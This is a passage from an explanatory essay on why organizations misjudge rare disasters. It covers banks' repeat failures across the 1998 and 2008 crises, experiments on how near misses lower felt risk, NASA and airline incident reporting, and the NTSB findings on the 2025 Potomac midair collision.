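The pattern did not depend on who was in charge, since it was no different in the 43% of banks that had the same chief executive in 1998 and 2006. The expectation of a government rescue does not explain it well either. The pattern appeared only in the larger half of the sample, but that half included banks with as little as about $2 billion in assets, far too small to count on a rescue. It was no stronger among banks with more than $50 billion.

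The 51 banks that did badly in both crises had grown much faster than the others before each one and had about 30% more leverage. Short-term funding made up 27% of their liabilities in 1997 and 18% in 2006, compared with 9% and 8.5% at the other banks. They may have learned something from the first crisis, but in 2006 they still relied on short-term funding about twice as heavily as the others. Short-term funding does not explain the link between banks' performance in the two crises, and rapid growth explains only about a quarter of it. Fahlenbrach and colleagues attribute the rest to unmeasured features of a bank's culture or business.

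Some bankers said they had learned from 1998. Lehman's chief executive said in March 2008 that the firm had "learned a ton" in 1998, when he was already running it. Lehman went bankrupt six months later. A senior executive at Credit Suisse also credited the lessons of 1998, and this claim may have been better founded, since the bank came through the later crisis relatively well.

The study ranks banks against one another, so it would miss a lesson that all of them had learned equally. It also leaves out banks that disappeared between the crises. Fahlenbrach and colleagues note that some banks may have moved into assets that looked safer, such as highly rated mortgage securities, and been unlucky. They also note that keeping a risky model could have been in shareholders' interests if the profits in good years outweighed the greater chance of failure. In that case, a bank could have understood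 the warning of 1998 and decided not to change.

### What insiders did with their own money

A banker who expects a crash but profits from ignoring it at work still has reason to protect his own savings. How insiders handled their shares and houses can therefore help show whether they misjudged the risk or ignored it for profit.

Bhagat and Bolton (2011) describe the "managerial incentives hypothesis", that pay schemes led bank executives to take excessive risks that benefited themselves at the expense of long-term shareholders. They cite a study that argued the pay structure of executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers made this a serious possibility.

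*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2009) came to the opposite conclusion. Bank CEOs did not reduce their shareholdings before the crisis, and there is no evidence that they hedged them, so they suffered extremely large losses. Paying CEOs more in stock options was not associated with worse bank performance. Banks whose CEOs' interests were closest to those of shareholders performed no better, and perhaps worse.

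This is strong evidence against the idea that bank chiefs saw the crash coming and kept quiet, but it does not show that they misjudged the odds. Suppose a strategy adds $10 million a year to a chief's pay and carries a 5% annual chance of wiping out $100 million of his shares. His expected loss is $5 million a year, so he gains on average. A chief who judged the risk correctly could still take it and lose the $100 million. If shareholders also gain from such gambles because creditors or taxpayers bear the worst losses, aligning a chief's interests with those of shareholders will not make a bank safer.

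Cheng and colleagues studied managers lower in the hierarchy, who traded and priced mortgage securities. They drew 400 of them from the guest list of the industry's main conference in 2006 and used public records to trace every home they had bought or sold. They compared these managers with 400 stock analysts, who worked at similar firms but did not cover homebuilders, and 400 lawyers outside property law. If the mortgage managers knew that a crash was coming, they should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more.

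They did neither. In each of those years they sold fewer homes per homeowner than the analysts. In 2005 they bought 12.1 second or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. The gap with the analysts was wider in southern California, where the bubble was larger, than in New York. Over the decade, their housing investments did significantly worse than those of the other two groups.

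Bigger bonuses may explain some of the purchases. The specialists' recorded income rose by about 37% between the early 2000s and the boom, compared with 16% for the analysts. But if they had expected a crash, they should also have expected their bonuses to stop and bought less expensive homes relative to their income. Cheng and colleagues found little sign that they did, though the income data are noisy. The specialists were also quicker than the others to sell their boom-time homes between 2007 and 2009, which suggests that they had expected their higher income to last.

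The official US inquiry into the crisis concluded that there had been warnings inside financial firms, and lawsuits later uncovered e-mails in which staff called their own products garbage. Still, a trader can know that a particular bundle of loans is bad without believing that house prices will fall across the whole country. The specialists were not subprime borrowers (borrowers with poor credit), so their own home purchases are weak evidence of what they thought of subprime loans. They may also have hedged in ways that property records do not show.

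| | Bank chiefs' own shares | Mortgage specialists' own homes | Banks hurt in 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If they misjudged the probability | Keep them | Buy as usual | Take less risk while the memory lasts |
| If pay or rescue made the risk worthwhile | Sell if a crash looks near, otherwise keep them | Buy fewer | Change little, because the rewards are the same |
| If they kept an old business model | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Do badly again |
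| What happened | Kept them | Bought more | Did badly again |

Insiders' own home purchases are the best evidence that they misjudged the probability of a crash, because no bonus or government rescue would have covered their losses on a second house. The 1998 comparison is evidence against the simplest version of disaster myopia, in which a recent shock makes a bank more cautious. Incentives may still have shaped what people believed. As Cheng and colleagues note, badly designed pay can distort an employee's judgment as well as conduct, and a trader whose bonus depends on rising house prices has little reason to look for evidence that they will fall. Haldane's banker described a similar attitude to severe stress tests.

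### Stress tests imposed from outside

Haldane proposed that the authorities, rather than the banks, should design extreme scenarios, which all banks would regularly work through. The authorities would then add the banks' reactions, such as hurried asset sales, to the exercise to see how they would hurt other banks. Executives would have to explain how they would respond. Regulators would use the results, which banks might also have to publish, in setting capital requirements.

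This addresses the seminar banker's first reason, since staff no longer need an incentive to run a severe test. It also weakens the threshold heuristic, because a bank has to calculate its losses even if it thinks the scenario is very unlikely. Haldane also supported "reverse" stress tests, in which a bank assumes it has failed and works out what could have caused the failure.

The weak point of this approach is that it relies on the authorities' own judgment. Haldane argued that authorities should be less prone to disaster myopia than banks, but he said in the same speech that long periods of stability are just as likely to lull officials. The tests they had required before 2007 also relied too heavily on the golden decade. Cornand and Gimet likewise want regulators to set the scenarios, but they acknowledge in a footnote that Haldane found both banks and authorities myopic.

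US regulators adopted much of this approach in 2009. They tested the 19 largest banks against a deeper recession than expected, published each bank's results and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital. The Federal Reserve then made such tests routine. Large US banks came through the pandemic recession of 2020, but governments supported households and companies so heavily that the banks' survival is weak evidence that the tests worked.

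Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the day after its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Essentially the same position had ruined American savings and loan institutions decades earlier. The bank had grown so quickly that, under rules loosened in 2019, it was not due to take the Federal Reserve's stress test until 2024.

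The test would probably have missed the danger anyway. The severe scenario for 2022 combined a deep recession with short-term interest rates close to zero, much as in 2008. Under those conditions, the bank's bonds would have gained value. The officials had prepared for a crisis like the last one, as the availability heuristic would lead us to expect.

The Federal Reserve's review of the collapse found that the bank had repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive a run. When its models showed too much exposure to interest rates, managers changed the assumptions instead of reducing the exposure. Afterward, the authorities guaranteed all deposits, including those above the insured limit, so large depositors have more reason to expect a rescue next time.

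## Experiments on how people judge near misses

Bankers who came through the 1998 crisis could credit their survival to luck or to good management, and nobody can rerun that year to find out which belief made a bank careless. Experimenters can approximate a rerun by giving two groups the same facts about a danger, describing an earlier lucky escape to only one of them, and comparing what the groups do next.

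Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University ran a series of studies with this design, usually with one or two co-authors. In *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen distinguish harrowing escapes, which leave people shaken and looking for lessons, from small everyday failures that do no immediate harm and pass without comment. They consider the everyday failures more common and more pernicious.

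### One manager, three endings

Dillon and Tinsley (2008) wrote a case in which the manager of an unmanned space mission, short of time, skips a peer review and does not investigate a possible design flaw. The case had three versions, identical up to the launch. In the success version, the spacecraft works. In the near-miss version, the flaw causes a problem, but the craft can keep sending data because the sun happens to be in the right position. In the failure version, the flaw causes the same problem, the sun is in the wrong position, and the mission fails.

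Each participant read one version and rated the manager. Some were students and others worked for NASA or its contractors. Ratings after the success and the near miss were similar, and both differed significantly from ratings after the failure.

Outcome bias predicts that people will rate the manager lower after a failure than after a success. The near miss involved the same shortcuts and defect as the failure and differed only in the position of the sun, but participants still judged it like the success. They seem to have judged the manager by whether harm occurred and given little weight to how close it came.

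The decisions were the same in all three versions, so a strictly fair rater would give the manager the same mark each time. Judging the unlucky manager harshly is therefore as much a mistake as judging the lucky one mildly. But someone who reads the near-miss version also learns that the flaw was real, which the success version does not reveal. Dillon and Tinsley argue that when an organization doesn't hold managers accountable for near misses, both it and the managers lose a chance to learn. However, a manager who expects blame for a near miss has a reason not to report it. An organization could reduce this problem by investigating the flaw without lowering the manager's rating.

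### The same storm, with and without past escapes

Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether a near miss changes the next decision. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and were rewarded according to their performance. They entered the rover's operations day by day and could look up information such as the likely damage to its wheels. On one day, the forecast gave a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, and a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, so the chance of losing the rover by driving on was about 38%.

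Both groups received the same failure data. The online supplement to Dillon and Tinsley shows that only the near-miss group read an extra paragraph, which stated that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged.

About three-quarters of the near-miss group drove on, compared with 13% of the others. Both groups knew that the chance of wheel failure in a storm was 40%, but the people who knew about the past near misses were far more willing to accept that risk.

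This shows that the extra paragraph changed the decision, but not which group decided better. That depends on how much the participants would gain by driving and how much they would lose if they lost the rover. If the reward for driving was high enough, the cautious group made the mistake.

### Flood insurance and evacuation

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) moved from spacecraft to household decisions in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. Some of their participants came from the general public, and others had a particular interest in risk and natural disasters.

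In the first study, participants chose how much flood insurance to buy. Those who had information about a past near miss were less likely to buy it, both among the general public and among people with an interest in risk. According to the Newswise press release *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, some of them chose no insurance.

The second study asked participants whether they would evacuate as a hurricane approached. Dillon and colleagues also varied the stated probability that the hurricane would cause damage, to see whether a clear enough statistic would override the near-miss information. The near-miss information still had a strong effect.

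The press release goes too far in describing the second group as professional risk experts, since an interest in risk is not the same as professional expertise. It also goes too far in saying that participants had "experienced" a near miss, since they read about escapes in a scenario and had not necessarily been through a storm.

### When the same escape makes people more careful

Tinsley and colleagues found in 2012 that the effect can reverse. People who saw a near miss as a sign of resilience underestimated the danger next time and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a sign of vulnerability took more. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a house, going on a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and running a deep-water oil rig as a dangerous storm approached, and among people with different levels of expertise.

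Dillon explains in *Close encounters* that how people interpret a near miss depends on whether the story contains harm. If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city and leaves no damage, residents can easily conclude that their houses are strong. If they also hear how the storm almost hurt someone, the same escape reminds them that they are vulnerable. She advises officials not to rely on probabilities and costs alone, because people with different past experiences interpret the same figures differently.

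An organization could apply this advice by changing how it writes up incidents. "The backup seal held" and "one more seal and we would have lost the vehicle" can describe the same flight, and the experiments suggest that the wording would affect what a review board does next. But a safety team could also manipulate the board by describing every minor fault as a near catastrophe. This would push the board towards excessive caution, and the experiments do not show how many such reports people would read before they stopped reacting.

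The experiments also do not show what happens when people disagree. Participants generally decided alone, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch, engineers and managers discussed the same damaged flights and drew opposite conclusions. Dillon notes that if some members of a group have had resilient near misses and others vulnerable ones, nobody knows which interpretation will dominate when the group discusses them.

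### What changes, the probability or the feeling

Dillon and Tinsley distinguish calculated risk from felt risk because two people can agree that there is a 40% chance of disaster and still feel very differently about it. They considered whether participants had revised their estimate of the probability, as a Bayesian would after seeing the rover survive several storms, but concluded that the main change was a fall in felt risk.

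They suggest that this is because people work out a probability by following rules, while a feeling of risk comes from associations, such as the link between "storm" and "nothing happened". Dillon later added that a near miss seems to change how people imagine the consequences. People may still think a hurricane is as likely as before but picture less damage.

Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, instead attributes the riskier decisions to base-rate neglect, the habit of giving too little weight to how often something happens in general and too much to the case at hand. In four studies, he tested whether people neglect the general rate more when they think about an event in concrete detail than when they think about it abstractly.

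The two explanations suggest different remedies. If people are neglecting the base rate, prompting them to consider the general statistics should help. If they already know the statistics but no longer feel afraid, repeating the numbers will do little. The evacuation study favours the second explanation, since the near-miss effect persisted when the researchers varied the stated probability, but it is not decisive. People who have just read that a risk is 40% can easily give that answer when asked, whatever they privately believe. Some participants who seemed to have changed only their feelings may have stopped trusting the figure.

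### NASA's unmanned missions, 1989–2010

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who read about invented events. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, a study led by Dillon, used NASA's database of real anomaly reports from unmanned missions. Her co-author Edward Rogers was chief knowledge officer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center.

The researchers studied when NASA's staff were more likely to report a near miss instead of recording it as a success. Reporting rose with the safety climate, meaning how strongly leaders emphasized safety compared with other goals such as efficiency. It also rose with the stakes of the project, meaning how significant the organization said it was, and the two conditions also worked in combination. In later laboratory experiments, the researchers confirmed that each condition by itself made people more likely to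 distinguish a near miss from a success.

In BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), study co-author Peter Madsen says leaders must back up what they say about safety because employees quickly notice what managers really value. According to the article, Columbia flew when NASA was reporting few near misses. This fits the history of the foam, although the study covered unmanned missions and Columbia had a crew.

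A rise in reports is hard to interpret by itself. Staff may have recognized more near misses, felt safer reporting the ones they already recognized, or had more near misses to report. Leaders also tend to talk about safety after an accident, and the period includes the loss of Columbia, which gave everyone at NASA reason to look harder at anomalies. The laboratory experiments help with this problem because the experimenters decided who received which message. But the participants' careers were not at stake, so the experiments are much better evidence about whether people recognize a near miss than about whether they dare to report one.

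Recording near misses as successes also distorts the statistics an organization uses to judge its own reliability. *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History*, a NASA paper, points out that a programme with many near misses can look more reliable than a consistently healthy one that has had a single unusual failure. Suppose programme A has flown 20 times without a loss, but on 6 of those flights the crew had only an even chance of surviving. Programme B has flown 20 times with one loss and no near misses. A's recorded success rate is 100% and B's is 95%. But the chance that all six of A's dangerous flights would end well was only 1 in 64, and on average A would have lost three of them. The paper recommends adding near misses to the pass/fail record.

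### Evidence from outside the scenarios

Other researchers have studied how people behave after near misses in real storms, simulators and games with money at stake, and the results are mixed. Dillon, Tinsley and Madsen also looked for effects in airline data, according to the Georgetown McDonough School of Business.

de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, interviewed 871 residents of flood-prone parts of Florida in 2019, while forecasters were warning that the hurricane might strike. Dorian reached Category 5, the top of the scale, but never made landfall in Florida. A few months later the researchers surveyed 255 of the same households again.

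The residents' average score for worry about flooding fell from 2.6 to 2.4. Their estimates of the yearly probability of a flood and of the cost of repairs did not change significantly, and neither did their answers about whether the risk was high enough to concern them. This resembles the split between felt and calculated risk that Dillon and Tinsley reported, although the fall in worry is small. The residents also became more willing to take risks in general, as their average score for risk aversion fell from 3.9 to 2.8 on an 11-point scale.

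These changes may only show people calming down, since people worry more when a hurricane is offshore than a few months later. To show that Dorian left residents less worried than they would otherwise have been, the researchers would have needed to interview them before the storm formed or compare them with similar people it never threatened. Only 12% of the people they first contacted agreed to take part, and almost half of those who did were 65 or older.

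Officials often worry about a "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore a warning because an earlier one was a false alarm. Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996. People there evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the needless evacuation had only a minor influence on their decisions, and Dow and Cutter found no evidence of a cry-wolf effect.

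This finding does not directly contradict the near-miss experiments. A household that evacuated for Bertha learned that the warning had been premature, but not that staying at home was safe. The damage in the neighbouring state may also have led people to see the storm as a disaster that almost happened to them. The finding is still useful to an organization whose staff hesitate to raise the alarm for fear of losing credibility, though it rests on two storms in one state.

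Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022), in *The day after the disaster*, found that near misses made people slightly more careful. They pooled seven experiments in which 841 students played a computer game for small but real bonuses. In each of 400 rounds, a player chose a house in one of three villages and earned points for living there. One village was safe but earned players slightly fewer points. In the second, a disaster struck once in 100 rounds on average and hit 90% of the houses, while in the third, one struck once in 10 rounds and hit 9%. Any one house in either dangerous village therefore had the same 0.9% risk per round. The screen displayed these odds throughout.

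A near miss in this game was a disaster that destroyed neighbouring houses and spared the player's own. Liang and colleagues measured how much more often players moved house in the next round, in percentage points:

| What the player had just seen | Village with rare, large disasters | Village with frequent, small disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Own house hit | +53 | +45 |
| Neighbours hit, own house spared | +14 | +8 |
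| Another village hit | No significant change | No significant change |

The players saw blackened houses around their own, so this was close to the vulnerable kind of near miss, and Tinsley and colleagues would predict a little extra caution. But the increase in moves is weak evidence of better judgment. The odds were fixed and visible, so players learned nothing new from a near miss. Many players also moved to another house in the same village after a disaster, which lost them points and left their risk unchanged.

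*Near-Miss Deterrence* reports two experiments, with 2,049 participants in total, on a different kind of close call. Participants who got away with cheating but felt they had come close to punishment cheated less afterwards. Here too, participants were thinking about what had almost happened to them.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Crash Risks May Spike Immediately After a Near Miss* describes a driving-simulator experiment by the psychologists Dariusz Dolinski and Ewa Odachowska. On busy simulated city streets, volunteers who had just had a near miss were almost three times as likely to crash in the next dangerous situation as those who had not. They may have been too distracted to react quickly, so the result may have little to do with how they judged the risk. For organizations, it suggests that the minutes after an incident are a bad time to continue as normal, whatever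 staff believe about the danger.

Near misses therefore made people bolder in some studies and more careful in others, and the distinction between resilient and vulnerable readings can explain both. But if we call a near miss "resilient" only after seeing that people relaxed, no result could prove the theory wrong. The 2012 experiments avoid this problem because the researchers chose the description before measuring the response. Real incidents rarely come with a description, so it is much harder to predict how a particular team will interpret one.

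### Some people are more easily reassured

How someone judges a near miss depends partly on their general tendency to read near misses as signs of vulnerability or of resilience. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire that measures this tendency, the Near-Miss Appraisal Scale. Its developers wrote 21 items and gave them to 298 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They then kept 10 of the items after using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how much each item reveals about the trait being measured.

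The researchers compared scores on the new scale with scores on two existing scales, one of risk taking and one of locus of control (how far people believe they control what happens to them), to check that the new scale measured something distinct. Scores on the new scale also predicted how people responded to a scenario about a near-miss disaster. The researchers concluded that the response to a near miss depends on the person as well as on the event.

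A company could use this result to decide who should review its incidents. If everyone on a review panel tends to find near misses reassuring, the panel will probably clear too many of them, while a mixed panel would at least argue about them. Selecting staff by their scores would be premature, however, because predicting someone's answer to an imaginary disaster is very different from predicting how an engineer will act with a launch date approaching.

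### When feeling safer is correct

The experimenters call the reassurance people draw from near misses illegitimate. Whether it is depends on how much people should have trusted the stated probability. As the two-factor risk calculation showed, someone who does not know whether a barrier works should be more confident in it after seeing it hold.

If thorough tests show that a storm wrecks a rover's wheels 40% of the time, and the operator trusts that figure completely, then the fact that the rover survived earlier storms shouldn't change the operator's estimate. The rover was lucky, and the chance of failure in the next storm is still 40%.

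Now suppose the operator thinks there is an 80% chance that the engineers' 40% figure is right and a 20% chance that they were too pessimistic and the true figure is 5%. Her overall estimate is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.33. She then learns that the rover has survived three storms. The chance of this is 0.6³, or about 0.22, if the engineers were right, and 0.95³, or about 0.86, if they were too pessimistic. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in the engineers' figure should fall from 80% to about 50%, and her estimate of the risk from 33% to about 23%. She has good reason to feel safer, though a 23% chance of losing the rover is still high.

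An experimenter who treats the 40% as certain would count her reaction as a bias. This is a fair criticism of the scenarios, since people outside laboratories have learned that official estimates are sometimes wrong, but it does not explain all of the results. Tinsley and colleagues found that the way people interpreted an escape could reverse its effect on their precautions. Changing a few words about what almost happened should not alter anyone's estimate of how strong a house is, unless the words add a fact.

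How much people can learn from a near miss also depends on whether it tested anything. A family whose house came through a Category 3 hurricane undamaged knows more about how well the house withstands storms, but a Florida family that Hurricane Dorian missed learned nothing about theirs.

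## Airlines and the limits of incident reporting

Most participants in the near-miss experiments judged a near miss alone and had nobody to report it to. Airlines collect thousands of near-miss reports and search them for causes. Downer (2017), in *Book Review*, attributes the industry's safety to decades of learning from such incidents. Commercial aviation had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. The same rate today would mean more than 7,000 a year. In 2016, scheduled US airlines completed their sixth consecutive year without a fatality.

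On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Pilots and controllers had been reporting close calls between planes and helicopters in that area for decades.

### How aviation collects its small failures

A pilot who makes a dangerous mistake may be the only person who knows about it, and has good reason to keep quiet if reporting it could end their career. US aviation therefore gives people who report their own errors limited protection from punishment. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes the arrangements in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), its final report on the Washington collision.

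The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control, set up the oldest reporting programme with NASA in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send their reports to NASA, whose analysts remove identifying details and put the reports in a public database. Federal rules forbid the FAA to use the reports in enforcement.

Airlines run similar programmes for their own staff. A committee of managers, union representatives and FAA officials reads each report and looks for problems to fix. The airline cannot discipline anyone on the basis of a report that the committee accepts. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, gross negligence, crimes, or drug and alcohol use. Air traffic controllers have a parallel programme, and the FAA matches their reports with pilots' reports of the same event.

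People cannot report what they did not notice, so airlines also analyse data from flight recorders. Since 2007 government and industry have pooled these data with voluntary reports and radar records through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. A contractor removes identifying details before sharing the results, so competitors can learn from one another's failures without exposing their own. Participation grew from 42 organizations in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines.

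The FAA would struggle to investigate its own controllers impartially. Congress made the NTSB, an independent agency, responsible for establishing the probable cause of all civil aviation accidents and serious incidents in the country, according to its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The NTSB cannot fine anyone or order a change. It addresses each recommendation to a named organization and grades the response. The law requires the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, to reply within 90 days, but it can refuse. When the NTSB recommended that more aircraft carry equipment that shows pilots the traffic around them, the FAA replied in November 2024 that its existing requirements were adequate.

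### Which near misses airlines learn from

Some near misses are hard to overlook, such as when a Boeing 747 cleared a hotel near Heathrow by a few feet in 1989 and sent guests screaming into the street. But Downer points out that a controller who almost confuses two flights' call signs may never realize it.

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, tested which events led US airlines to improve. They analysed data from 1990 to 2007 with fixed-effects Poisson regressions, a standard method for explaining counts of rare events. Applied to accidents, a simple version has the form

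ln(expected number of accidents) = airline's own baseline + b × past events

If b is negative, airlines with more past events of that kind go on to have fewer accidents. The separate baseline for each airline, called a "fixed effect", lets the method compare an airline with itself at other times. An airline that always has more trouble, perhaps because it flies to difficult airports, therefore does not distort the result.

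Airlines improved after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents. They also improved after near misses with obvious danger, but not after near misses without clear warning signs. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* explains that airlines learned when a near miss fell into a recognized category and people already knew that this category had caused accidents. Fire on board and ice on the wings are the examples in Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016). The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline 'near misses' could improve safety* lists the events that seemed benign:

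- a crew member becoming incapacitated
- software or mechanical problems with cockpit displays
- poor handling of the plane as it slows down after landing
- congestion on taxiways
- nuisance warnings and false alarms

Some of this neglect may be sensible. Crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights, according to studies that Madsen cited in a press release, and no airline could investigate them all. A history of accidents is also good evidence that a category is dangerous. However, an airline that relies on this evidence gives a new danger little attention until it has killed someone.

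Part of the improvement after rivals' accidents could be due to regulation rather than learning, because regulators often respond to one airline's crash with rules for all of them. The study's data also end in the year ASIAS began, so they cannot show whether pooling data has helped airlines notice the events they used to miss.

Even an exact count of near misses can be hard to interpret. Madsen and colleagues cite a month of surveillance data from four US airports. No aircraft collided on the taxiways, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision:

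| Airport | Interactions between aircraft | Within 3 seconds of collision | Rate per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York JFK | 148,883 | 8 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 64,607 | 6 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 16,433 | 5 | 30.4 |
| Atlanta | 253,360 | 21 | 8.3 |

The researchers ask whether Atlanta was more likely to have a collision or was better at moving aircraft close together. According to Georgetown University, near collisions were 31% more frequent at Atlanta than at Minneapolis, but by these figures they were slightly rarer per interaction. Memphis has by far the highest rate, though it is based on only five events.

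Madsen and colleagues call the crash of Southwest Flight 1455 a clear example of normalization of deviance. In March 2000 its pilots made a steep, fast approach, known as a "slam dunk", to a runway at Burbank, California, that was short for a Boeing 737. The technique had worked before, but this time the plane broke through a metal fence, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Investigators concluded that the accident would probably not have happened on a longer runway, so a similar landing elsewhere could easily have been counted as a success. According to Claims Journal, Madsen advises airlines to look for events that the industry once considered unacceptable but that are now common.

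### Failure and success in the launch industry

Airlines have so few crashes that it is difficult to compare what they learn from failure and from success. Rockets fail more often. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) notes that launch failures are also hard to conceal. In *Failing to learn*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied the global orbital launch industry from 1957 to 2004.

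Madsen and Desai found that organizations learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that knowledge gained from failure faded more slowly. How much they learned also depended on their previous experience and the severity of the failure. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* summarizes the main result as an increase in the chance of success with the number of past failures. It also notes that the findings of qualitative fieldwork are less encouraging, and make almost any learning from failure surprising. One possible reason for the difference is that organizations that give up after a failure have no later launches to count, which would make the launch data overstate how much organizations learn from failure.

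A rocket launch that reaches orbit despite a fault normally counts as a success, so near misses are probably among the launches from which organizations learned least. Yet a safe airline has mostly near misses to learn from.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

Flight 5342, which PSA Airlines operated for American Airlines, was approaching runway 33 at Reagan National at night while an Army Black Hawk flew south along the Potomac on Helicopter Route 4. The controller, who was handling both planes and helicopters, told the helicopter crew about the airliner. The instructor pilot said he had it in sight, but he had not positively identified the right aircraft. He asked for visual separation, which meant the crew would stay clear of the airliner by eye. The two aircraft collided about 278 feet above sea level.

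The maximum altitude on that part of Route 4 was 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the river's east bank would pass only about 75 feet below a plane on the normal descent to runway 33, and the gap was smaller farther out over the water. Most of the Army pilots the NTSB interviewed wrongly assumed that staying at or below the published altitude kept them clear of airliners. Between January 2024 and January 2025, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights on that stretch exceeded the limit at some point.

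The routes were a response to a near miss. Controllers at the same airport had cleared an airliner and a helicopter for take-off at about the same time, and the airliner's captain braked to a stop about 130 feet from the river. The NTSB recommended a chart of helicopter routes, and the FAA published the first one in 1986. FAA rules required the agency to review such charts every year, but it could not give the NTSB a record of any review of this one.

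After the 2025 collision, investigators gathered what various organizations had recorded about close encounters between planes and helicopters near the airport:

| Record | Who could use it | Period | What it contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar tracks | FAA, ASIAS | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 encounters within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, 85 of them within 1,500 and 200 feet |
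| Pilots' reports to airlines | Airlines, ASIAS | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 close calls in 16,116 reports |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | FAA, ASIAS | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 close calls in 520 reports |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | FAA, ASIAS | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 close calls in 172,518 reports |
| NASA's public database | Anyone | 1988–2024 | 33 close calls |
| Army near-miss reports | Army | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | None near the airport |

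The figure of 15,214 overstates the danger, because it includes encounters in which the pilots could see each other and were legally keeping clear by eye. The 85 closest encounters, about two a month, are more worrying. Someone who knew nothing about how reliably pilots avoid each other at that distance would estimate, after 85 encounters without a collision, a 1 in 87 chance of collision each time (the mean of a Beta(1, 86) distribution). At two encounters a month, that would mean a collision every three or four years.

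The FAA had grounds for a lower estimate, because no airliner had hit a helicopter there since the agency published the route in 1986. If close encounters had been equally frequent throughout that period, about 1,000 would have ended without a collision, and the same method would predict one collision in roughly 39 years. By this rough calculation, even a record with no collisions was weak evidence that the route was safe enough for airliners.

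### Why the data did not trigger action

Some organizations had too little information. PSA received its share of the pooled data three to six months late and had no access to the radar counts. Airlines and controllers shared information about their failures with one another, but the Army and the civilian helicopter operators were not included. The Army did not take part in ASIAS and had no programme for analysing its helicopters' flight data. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that they were setting off collision alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

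The FAA's air traffic organization had less excuse, because it had most of the data. Its officials testified that their monitoring had not identified Reagan National as unusually risky. They monitored each airport's traffic as a whole and did not examine helicopters separately. By one common measure, the airport looked safer than average. Airliners there received 13.9 automatic instructions to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. But to avoid false alarms, the equipment does not give these instructions to descending planes below 900 feet, so the measure excluded conflicts where Route 4 passed under the approach to runway 33.

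The FAA also had no standard definition of "too close", so no number of encounters required anyone to act. Its software flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers mostly checked whether people had followed the rules, and they classified none of the encounters as a near midair collision. The agency began formal risk assessments when something in the system changed or when somebody had already identified a safety issue, and the routes had hardly changed since 1986.

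Some controllers did identify the problem. After a near collision in 2013, a working group at the airport's control tower proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach to runway 33. One member recalled hearing that this was impossible because of government continuity or security, but the NTSB found no record of the request or a reply. In 2022 the group proposed marking three collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft later collided. The FAA refused because its specification for the chart did not include hotspots. It used that term for dangerous places on the ground.

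This history strongly counters the charge of hindsight, because the controllers identified the location almost three years before the accident. Their warning reached officials who could act on it, but those officials refused the hotspots, citing the format of the chart rather than the risk of a collision.

The NTSB describes how visual separation was gradually normalized as the main way of managing mixed traffic. Homendy explains that controllers came to expect it to work because it had repeatedly worked, and so found it harder to notice when it was failing. Production pressure also contributed, because the airport accepted more arrivals than the tower could comfortably handle. Visual separation let controllers keep traffic moving, which they called "making it work". A retired FAA specialist told the NTSB that tower managers had discouraged incident reports because the reports made the facility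 look bad, although other controllers said they felt comfortable reporting.

Collecting incident reports therefore does not guarantee a response to them. US aviation had promised protection to people who reported incidents and had pooled the records of competing firms, but nobody had decided how many close encounters on Route 4 would require moving it, or who would have to do so. In the weeks after the collision, the FAA removed the stretch of the route beside the airport from its charts.

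On 1 May 2025 another Army Black Hawk came within 0.4 miles horizontally and 200 feet vertically of an airliner near Reagan National Airport, according to Fox 5 DC's *New NTSB report reveals details of near-miss at Reagan National Airport*. A controller told the airliner to abort its landing, and the NTSB investigated. Before the collision, aircraft there had come within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 13 times a day.

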